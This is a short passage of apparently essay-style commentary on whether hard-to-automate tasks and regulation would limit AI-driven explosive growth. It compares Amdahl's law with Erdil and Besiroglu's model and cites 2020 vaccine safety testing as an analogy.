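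Another objection is that some tasks will be hard to automate. Under Amdahl's law, if 10 percent of tasks stay at human speed, output can grow at most tenfold. For the same 10 percent, Erdil and Besiroglu's model allows 32-fold growth even on pessimistic assumptions, because people can partly make up for scarce human work by using more of what the machines produce. If 25 percent of tasks aren't automated, it allows 8-fold growth instead of 4-fold. The model suits work such as preparing samples, which a laboratory could do differently if staff were scarce. It suits waiting less well, because adding other resources doesn't make a mouse age faster.

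They also think regulation is unlikely to prevent explosive growth, because governments that restricted it would give up enormous wealth and military power. But that pressure may not be enough to shorten safety tests. In 2020, every week without a vaccine meant more deaths and large financial losses, and American regulators still asked for two months of safety data.
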